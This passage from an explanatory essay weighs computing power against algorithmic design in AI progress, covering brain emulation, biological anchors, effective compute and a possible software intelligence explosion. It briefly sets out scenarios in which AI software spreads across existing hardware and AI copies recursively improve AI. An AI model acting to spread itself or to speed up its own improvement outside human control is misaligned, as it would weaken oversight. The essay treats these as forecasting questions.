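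Igarashi's dates are for simulations based on measurements of the animal's cells and connections. That is why they are later than the Digital Brain, which had already reached 86 billion neurons. In his view, both computing power and data were still insufficient for such a simulation of a human brain in 2024. Arkhipov was referring only to the computer's capacity when he said a macaque brain could fit on Fugaku.

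Extrapolating from past trends is unreliable because the cost of mapping has fallen in jumps. If the cost for a mouse falls from billions of dollars to $100 million, as expected, the map could be finished before 2034. Measuring how strongly neurons affect each other may take longer because it requires a live animal. According to the Asimov Press essay, current readers may live to see an emulated human brain, probably within a few decades.

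### Does the worm matter for AI?

The failure to emulate a worm is weak evidence about AI built by other means. To emulate an animal, researchers have to recover the specific connection strengths and cell properties that produce its behavior, and many of these are hard to measure. A developer training an artificial network can use any parameters that work for the task, without knowing how living neurons would do it.

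Language models write fluent prose and working programs, although their developers had no map of any nervous system that uses language. People built these models without being able to copy even a worm's nervous system.

The worm results do count against plans that depend on copying the brain, such as Kurzweil's. So far, the hardware has become available much sooner than the knowledge of what to copy. For example, CerebroSim's developers had a computer large enough to simulate 100 trillion synapses, but they had almost no information about what to put in them.

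## How much of AI progress has come from computing power, and how much from design?

The record of AI development is more direct evidence about what limits AI than brain simulations are, but a comparison with the brain is still a useful place to start. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, the computation in the first 10⁹ seconds of a person's life (about 32 years) comes to:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

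Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. By these estimates, training GPT-4 took 20 times as much computation as those 32 years of life, and training Grok 4 took 500 times as much.

GPT-4 was still far from matching people at most mental work. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single scale of capability and finds that a model's score predicts how long a task it can do, measured by the time the task takes a person. By its formula, GPT-4's score corresponds to tasks of about four minutes, and the score of GPT-5, released in 2025, to tasks of about three hours.

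### What does passing a lifetime's computation show?

If the 10¹⁵ estimate is right, developers had enough training compute by 2023 but lacked a method that used it as well as the brain does. In that case, they could have reached human-level ability with a better learning method on the same chips, or by adding chips to make up for a wasteful method.

This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, the same 32 years would take 10²⁶ FLOP, five times GPT-4's total and a fifth of Grok 4's. At 10²¹ FLOP/s, they would take 10³⁰ FLOP, or 2,000 times Grok 4's total.

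Evolution also gives a baby's brain a head start, while a language model's training usually starts from random numbers. Counting only the computation in one lifetime leaves out whatever evolution did. But the human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in less than a gigabyte, so it is too small to list the strength of each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses. It can pass on a layout and rules for learning, which are closer to a design than to a trained network.

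People also learn from far less data than AI models do. Someone who heard 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 1.2 billion words in 30 years. Large AI companies train models on up to hundreds of trillions of tokens, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). That is roughly 100,000 times as much. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), the podcast's host, Patel, doubts that models have become much better at learning from little data in recent years. He thinks developers have mostly given them broader and better data.

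### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used the same kind of calculation to forecast when AI would transform the economy. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* explains that Open Philanthropy, where she was a senior researcher, had asked her for a report on when human-level AI would arrive.

Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods. Since nobody had built one, she took several reference points, or "anchors", from biology. The lifetime anchor is the 10²⁴ FLOP calculated above. The evolution anchor is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first ones appeared. She estimated that all the animals alive at any one time perform about 10²⁵ FLOP/s, and multiplied this by 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution to get about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

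The other anchors fall between these two. Most assume an artificial network that needs about as much compute to run as a brain, then use machine learning trends to estimate how much compute it would take to train. Cotra gave these middle anchors the most weight, with only 5% for the lifetime anchor and 10% for the evolution anchor. GPT-4's failure to match people with 20 times the lifetime anchor's compute therefore did not contradict her forecast.

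She estimated the date by projecting when developers could afford enough compute. She expected better algorithms to reduce the amount required, and cheaper chips and bigger budgets to increase the amount developers could buy. Her median estimate was around 2050.

The economist David Roodman objected in 2020 to the draft's "ecumenical" approach, according to a comment on the forum post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. The anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast date depends heavily on how much weight each one gets, and the weights do not come from biology.

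By 2026, Cotra's forecast looked right about the importance of scaling, but its date looked too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits Cotra with predicting the AI boom but says that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Most of the current forecasts it considers fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, though these could also be wrong.

Cotra's forecast seems to have been wrong mainly about design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports an argument that her date was over a decade too late because she underestimated improvements in software. She assumed that the computing power needed would halve every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years reduces it 16-fold in a decade, while a threefold improvement in software efficiency every year reduces it about 59,000-fold.

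### Combining chips and methods in one number

Researchers compare the two contributions by using a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the training compute, efficiency has tripled. A company can then use its existing chips to train a model that would have required three times as many chips with the old method.

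*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that between 2014 and 2023, the physical compute used to train language models grew about a millionfold and algorithmic efficiency grew 22,000-fold. Effective compute, the product of the two, therefore grew about 22-billion-fold, or 10.3 powers of ten. Physical compute contributed six of those powers, or about 58%.

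In a few fields, researchers can separate the effects of computing power and design by experiment. One example is SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. Fichte and colleagues ran solvers from 2019 on computers from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. As Ho and colleagues recount, both combinations solved about the same number of problems, so 20 years of better programs had helped about as much as 20 years of better hardware.

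A similar test is impractical for large language models because training GPT-4 on 1999 hardware would take far too long. Researchers instead have to estimate how much compute and design each contributed by comparing models that differ in compute, methods and data all at once.

### Why the estimates of efficiency differ

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures than the other main estimates:

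| Estimate | Evidence | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | About 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Scores on 38 benchmarks | About 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Models from 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 times, depending on how the results are combined | 2 to 200 (forecast for the next year) |
| Epoch AI's best guess | Earlier studies and examples | About 10 times | 2 to 50 |

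The 2024 estimate covers pre-training, the main phase in which a network learns to predict text. It starts from a formula for a model's prediction error:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Ho and his colleagues assumed that the effective values of *N* and *D* grew by a fixed percentage each year, and found the growth rates that best explained why newer models made fewer errors than older ones of the same size. From these rates, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months.

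Newer models usually had both more compute and better methods, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could inflate the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The 2025 paper begins with benchmark scores instead. It assumes that a model's capability, *C*, rises with the logarithm of its training compute, *F*:

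C = k × ln(F) + b

The slope *k* is how much a model gains from more compute, and *b* is the quality of its methods and data. Ho and his colleagues found an average *k* of 0.168 across three families of Meta's LLaMA models. They used these families because the models within each one share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

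Small differences in the slope *k* greatly change the estimated yearly gain. The slope is 0.20 for the LLaMA 2 models, which gives a gain of 4 times a year, and 0.12 for the LLaMA 3.1 models, which gives 20 times. A lower slope implies that extra compute helped less, so better methods must account for more of the same progress. The researchers were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

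MIRI's figure is higher partly because it tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of ability, even if other models reached that level earlier. Developers who are catching up can get there with less compute by copying known methods and training on the output of stronger models. The figure also includes post-training, the later phase in which developers train a model to follow instructions or solve problems.

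Each of MIRI's trend lines rests on few models, so a single pair of models can change the trend a lot. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain in efficiency recurred every month, the yearly gain would be 5¹², or about 244 million times. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would make them look better than they are at other work.

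The answer also depends on the level of ability researchers choose as a target, as Epoch AI found when it studied image recognition. An early method can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, so better methods appear to have contributed little. The same method might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a hard target, so better methods appear to account for nearly all the progress.

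### Is it the algorithms or the data?

The term "algorithmic efficiency" is misleading because the usual measurements also include the effect of better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data explains most of the gain. Developers used to train models on barely filtered web pages, but they now select and process their data heavily and include some text written by other models.

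Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured how much newer training recipes and newer data improve small models. They combined published recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of text from the same years, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times. The yearly rate they measured for both together implies a gain of about 15 times over the six years, less than the 44 times you get by multiplying the separate gains.

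The result may not hold at larger scales, because small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, while large ones can learn from almost anything useful. Patel and Han also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made larger training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. A test with a small, fixed computing budget doesn't measure that benefit.

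Some of the gain attributed to data comes from computing power. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the ability of BERT, an earlier language model, with 3% of the training compute. But DistilBERT could not have been made without first training BERT. Researchers usually leave the larger model's training compute out of the small model's total, which makes DistilBERT look like a thirtyfold improvement in design.

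### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the proportion of compute saved by the most important methods varies with scale. The definition of effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same proportion at every scale.

The researchers trained small language models and undid the main improvements of the past decade one at a time, including changes to how a network's weights are adjusted and how it records word order. Most of these improvements were each worth less than a doubling of compute. Together with the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, they were worth 7.9 times as much compute. With generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test, the total was about 76 times, far below 22,000.

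The transformer explains most of the difference. Before 2017, developers mostly used a network called an LSTM, which reads text in order and keeps a running summary. A transformer can compare all the words in a passage directly. To reach a fairly easy level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage.

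A second change was in how developers divided compute between a bigger model and more text. They had followed a 2020 rule that favoured bigger models, but in 2022 a DeepMind team showed that they should increase both equally. This made little difference in small runs but cut the compute needed at 2023 scale by a factor of about 3.7. Multiplying that by the transformer's 352 and by 2.6 for smaller improvements gives a total reduction of roughly 3,400 times. The transformer and the new rule account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale.

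Asking what share of these gains came from design alone therefore makes little sense. Developers in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match the transformer with LSTMs, but on tiny budgets the transformer's advantage would have been less than tenfold. Most of the gain required both the transformer and large budgets, so crediting it in full to both design and computing power counts it twice.

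The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers, all with the same improvement, which halves the compute they need. Their efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers. The first comparison can therefore show rapid progress even if nobody invents anything during those years.

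The figure of 352 comes from one set of experiments and a very long extrapolation, from LSTM runs of less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs of about 10²². More careful tuning might also improve the LSTM. Scale cannot explain all progress either. Epoch AI points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely cause.

### GPT-5 improved with less training compute

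OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year.

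Until late 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then found ways to use more post-training to teach models to reason at length before answering. In Epoch's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 may have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training could give equal performance after only $20 million of pre-training.

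The capability scores in Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper allow a rough estimate of how much this and other improvements contributed. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. With the average slope of 0.168, closing that gap through compute alone would take e^(1.05 ÷ 0.168), or about 500, times GPT-4's training compute. If GPT-5 used a fifth as much compute as Grok 4, it used about 10²⁶ FLOP, five times as much as GPT-4. Better methods and data would then account for the remaining factor of about 100. With the three LLaMA slopes, that factor ranges from about 40 to 1,300, but in each case methods and data contributed more than the extra training compute.

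In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, very large training runs did not always produce the best models. Most leading models released in that time used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly beat its competitors.

GPT-5 is weaker evidence against the importance of computing power than it first appears. Its training figures cover only the final run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Models that reason at length also use more compute to produce each answer.

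The saving may also be temporary. Post-training was cheap to increase because developers had spent so little on it. By one estimate, spending on it could grow tenfold every four months, which would turn $2 million into $200 million in eight months. After that, increasing it further would cost as much as increasing pre-training, so Epoch expected in 2025 that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

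### One model, two scores

System design can change an AI's performance even when training compute stays the same. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games without instructions, in which a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and win in as few actions as possible. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one version of the test and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

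The difference was in the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and controls what information is kept between actions. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's features, which save the model's hidden reasoning and summarise the history when it gets too long.

Extra computation does not explain the higher score. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, while the 62.7% run cost $26,000. Astra also used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's harness on the games it solved with both harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points above its best standard result.

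OpenAI had seen the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest parts of any record longer than 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

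OpenAI's harness seems only to have removed a handicap, by letting the model work the way its developers had trained it to. This limits what the case can show. A good harness let Astra use abilities it already had, but it did not bring Sol close to 99.9%. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the main test and Astra scored 62.7%, so the change of model mattered a great deal. That change may have involved more compute as well as better training.

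ARC Prize found that Astra, in OpenAI's harness, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the games' levels. It does not claim that Astra matches people in general, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known argument that computing power matters most is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that could use more computation had beaten methods that relied on human knowledge of the subject. In his view, building in expert knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off, while search and learning keep improving as computers get cheaper.

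His examples include chess, where programs that searched huge numbers of moves beat those that tried to imitate a master's understanding, and Go, where both search and learning from self-play were crucial. In speech and image recognition, systems that learned from data replaced ones with hand-made rules. He called the lesson bitter because researchers would rather succeed through their own insight into a problem.

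Scaling has continued to produce gains that fit this view. In the LLaMA families, larger models trained the same way reliably scored higher. Ho and colleagues attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in language models between 2012 and 2023 to scaling, and the rest to better algorithms. They calculated these shares by averaging how much each factor improved predicted performance across the different orders in which the factors could be added.

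Computing power's share may have fallen since then. The 2025 paper finds that the best models gained about 0.55 points of capability a year. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, which adds only 0.24 points at the average rate at which capability rises with compute. Better methods and data add about 0.30. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the two have recently contributed about equally, though GPT-5 alone suggests a larger contribution from methods and data.

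Sutton's argument also involves design, because people had to invent the search and learning methods that could use more computation, and some of these methods use it much better than others. The LSTM and the transformer are both general methods that learn from data, so his advice would not have helped a researcher in 2017 choose between them. The difference in their performance was modest in small experiments and became very large only with more computation.

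Defenders of computing power can reply that large computing budgets make such designs discoverable. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that if computation had never become cheaper, even very talented researchers would not have found most of the clever new methods, because they would have run fewer experiments and spent their time on small tweaks with no lasting value.

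OpenAI's use of compute supports part of this reply. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments, rather than for final training runs or answering users. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A developer without much computing power may therefore be unable to tell which of its ideas would work at large scale.

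## Would computing power limit AI beyond the human level?

Once an AI system can do a person's mental work, its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow, and the copies can work on improving AI. If the number of chips stays the same, how far they can improve it depends on how much computing power each copy needs and on whether research can still speed up.

### Copies on chips that already exist

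Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described hardware overhang in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) as a scenario in which computers keep getting cheaper while the software for human-level intelligence proves very hard to develop. By the time someone develops it, cheap machines that can run it are already everywhere. The software could spread across them, and AI systems might soon outnumber people.

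In *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an Nvidia 4090 graphics card, could run a system as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. This assumes that developers already know how to build the system and have spent a few years making it efficient. He starts from Carlsmith's count of spikes and allows one FLOP for each, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. He argues that a program could need less than this by carrying out the brain's methods directly instead of imitating neurons. He guesses that this saves a factor of about 100, but admits that he gives no justification for the number.

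Other forecasters expected human-level AI to need much more computing power. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times his figure, even though the question used a much less demanding standard for human ability.

The running cost determines how large an overhang would be. Suppose a copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure. Lux, the US government machine with about 4,000 AMD chips, has a peak of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. If the software sustains 30% of that:

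0.3 × 2 × 10¹⁹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 6,000 copies

That is 1.5 copies per chip. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour per chip, each copy would cost $2 an hour, and a company with 100,000 such chips could run 150,000 copies. Lux could run 60,000 copies if each needs Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 20 if each needs the Metaculus median. If a copy needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, Lux could run only one, at less than a hundredth of human speed.

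### What could prevent a sudden jump?

Memory might allow far fewer copies than arithmetic does. Lux's chips hold about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. If each copy has 10¹⁴ synaptic weights of one byte each, only 11 copies fit. Copies that never learn could share one set of weights, but a copy that learns while working needs to store its own changes. Byrnes argues that a brain has learned far less than its number of synapses suggests, at most about 100 billion bits. At that size, or 12.5 gigabytes each, 92,000 copies would fit in Lux. Nobody has measured how much a brain has learned, so estimates of the number of copies could be thousands of times too high or too low.

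The computation needed for training is even more uncertain. A system that runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and learns as people do would need about 10²³ FLOP for 32 years of experience. Byrnes points out that extrapolating from the language models of 2023 gives a ratio of training compute to running compute about ten million times higher, which would mean 10³⁰ FLOP. At 30% of its peak, Lux would take under five hours to perform 10²³ FLOP and more than 5,000 years to perform 10³⁰. The five-hour figure assumes that developers could compress 32 years of learning into that time, which may be impossible if each step depends on the last. A method that needs little computing power to run therefore creates an immediate overhang only if it also needs little to train, or if somebody has already trained it.

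The history of AI development is also evidence against a sudden jump. Developers have improved AI in many steps and have usually tried each new method on large clusters soon after finding it, so they have rarely left much useful hardware idle. If this continues, the first human-level system may barely run on the largest cluster and become cheaper to run over the following years. Byrnes replies that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on huge ones, so a startup or university group might find a much more efficient method first.

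The shift towards post-training in late 2024 was a small example of an overhang, because developers already had plenty of chips for it. Capabilities rose quickly, but the models did not suddenly surpass people at everything. A method that used chips thousands of times more efficiently could have a much larger effect, and past progress gives little evidence about whether such a method exists.

### AI that improves its own software

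An overhang also arises whenever a company finishes training a model, because the chips that trained it can then run it. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4. The cluster must sustain about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Suppose also that the model uses 300 billion parameters for each token, at 2 FLOP per parameter. A copy writing ten tokens a second then needs 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, so the cluster could run about 430,000 copies if it ran them as efficiently as it trained the model.

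*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, also estimates hundreds of thousands of copies and expects many millions within a few years. It considers what would happen if these copies could do everything that AI researchers do, but warns that the first ones might be very inefficient. If a copy has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

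In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine of more than human intelligence could design better machines, which would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *New report* calls the central question the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better an AI becomes when people or machines use its thinking to improve AI. Many sceptics expect the need for new chips and factories to delay this process. Forethought's argument avoids this objection by assuming that the number of chips stays fixed and only the software improves.

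Its example begins with one AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. If doubling efficiency again takes six papers, the two systems need three months. If the next doubling takes 18 papers, four systems need four and a half months. Progress slows because ideas get harder to find, so the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, while the number of systems only doubles.

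Suppose that each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The first still takes two months, but the second takes 1.5 months and the third 1.125. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, so in this simple model infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months, though in reality physical limits would stop the process.

Forethought summarises the difference with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up if *r* is above 1. If *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. If *r* is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

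Past data on image recognition give an *r* of about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, partly because gains from better training, prompting and tool use can multiply each other. But researchers made those past gains while their computers were also getting faster. To allow for fixed hardware, Forethought lowers its guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range that allows for either outcome.

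Training time could also slow the process, since a large model takes months to train. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run could take a third as long and still have ten times the effective compute. Forethought expects training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, though this depends on efficiency continuing to improve quickly.

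### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

The main objection to the idea that software alone could accelerate AI progress is that AI researchers need computing power to run experiments. A million artificial researchers might all have to wait for the same limited supply of chips.

In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of computing. If a company then uses twice as much computing power per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If it uses four times as much, the elasticity is 2, and if it changes nothing, the elasticity is 0. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, so a shortage of one limits how much the other can help. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

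A standard formula relates the pace of research to computing power, *K*, and researchers' labour, *L*:

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). If *K* stays at 1 and labour grows from 1, the formula gives the following results:

| Elasticity | ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with a million times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
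| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | About 250,000 | No limit |

Epoch AI has argued that an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, which economists found between labour and capital in American manufacturing, would stop a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's original argument, replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that most such estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. They are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a millionfold increase in labour, or of workers becoming smarter and thinking faster.

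Davidson also argues that researchers need experiments rather than chips as such, and that more efficient software lets them run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. But according to Davidson, the number of experiments of that size that the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown much faster than the supply of AI chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down.

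He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, computing power would barely hold back an explosion at first but could matter greatly later. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. At recent rates, that is roughly three to five years of progress from chips and software together. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a higher chance, about 60%, that a software explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year. They put the chance of more than ten years of progress in that time at about 20%. All these estimates rest heavily on judgement, because nobody has observed research with nearly as much artificial labour as an explosion would involve.

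### Two opposite answers from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They then looked at how each company's computing power per employee changed as wages rose relative to the price of computing.

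Their first model treats computing power as the input and estimates an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of 2.58. At that value the two are strong substitutes, so artificial researchers could speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips. Their second model instead treats the number of experiments at the scale of the largest models as the input, and its estimate is −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without more large experiments.

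A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth of what it was while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much computing power per researcher. Measured in FLOPs, the elasticity is 2. But suppose the largest models also need 100 times as much compute as before. Each experiment at that scale now costs ten times as much, and the company still runs the same number per researcher. Measured in experiments, the elasticity is 0, because the company did not substitute labour for experiments when experiments became more expensive.

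The second result has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second model also uses training compute to explain a quantity calculated from training compute, so a result near zero is likely even if researchers could do without some large experiments.

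The first result is not very secure either. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the elasticity to 1.49, with a large margin of error. Calculating the price of computing differently gives 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. The evidence therefore does not rule out either relationship.

If labour and computing power are substitutes, an intelligence explosion requires only that artificial researchers improve software faster than ideas get harder to find. If they are complements, it requires each improvement to make the next one so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers would also have caused an explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

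### Are the feedback loops strong enough yet?

By 2026, AI systems were doing enough research for economists to try a different test. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues calculated how much AI has to improve research for progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or people. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

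They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both tripled each year, so tripling efficiency requires tripling effort. Judging from past models, tripling efficiency raises the index by about 7 points. For progress to sustain itself, those 7 points must in turn triple research effort, so each point must increase effort by about 15%.

The available evidence suggests that each one-point gain in a model's score raises productivity by about 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the company released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, 7 more points would not double research effort, but progress requires it to triple.

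Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point. Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI, which fits the view that making engineers faster speeds up only part of the work.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as in Epoch AI's best guess, and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the reported 9% would exceed it. So the conclusion that progress is not yet sustaining itself depends on how fast efficiency has grown and how much staff overestimate their own gains.

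AI is also contributing more to research. Anthropic reported that in tests of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds AI labour valuable, but AI labour now needs the same chips as experiments.

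Current AI agents run out of useful research ideas quickly. In a test described by Cunningham and colleagues, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements by human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. More computing power for the same agents would therefore have helped little in this task, while better agents might have gone further.

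An acceleration could also be brief if AI is much better at some tasks than others. If training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI makes one of them 100 times faster, the total falls from 100 hours to 50.5. Speeding up the fast process further can save at most another half hour, so larger gains would require people to improve the other process, or AI to learn how to. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a similar limit, in which better AI gets more research out of each chip but also has to take over the tasks that only people could do before. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it cannot show whether chips would be the limit once AI has taken over those tasks.

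The best new methods may also need ever larger computers, as the transformer did. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, better algorithms improve capability only up to a level set by the available training compute, so even a large number of new algorithms would soon stop helping. They also suggest that progress might continue on fixed hardware, because researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale only because they expected to have larger computers. If the number of chips stopped growing, people and AI systems would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small computers.

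### Chips, memory and electricity

Computing power will probably keep growing while AI improves, so an intelligence explosion would not have to depend on software alone. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues note that this is already happening at individual AI companies, but it is slower than improving software because companies have to build the chips and data centres.

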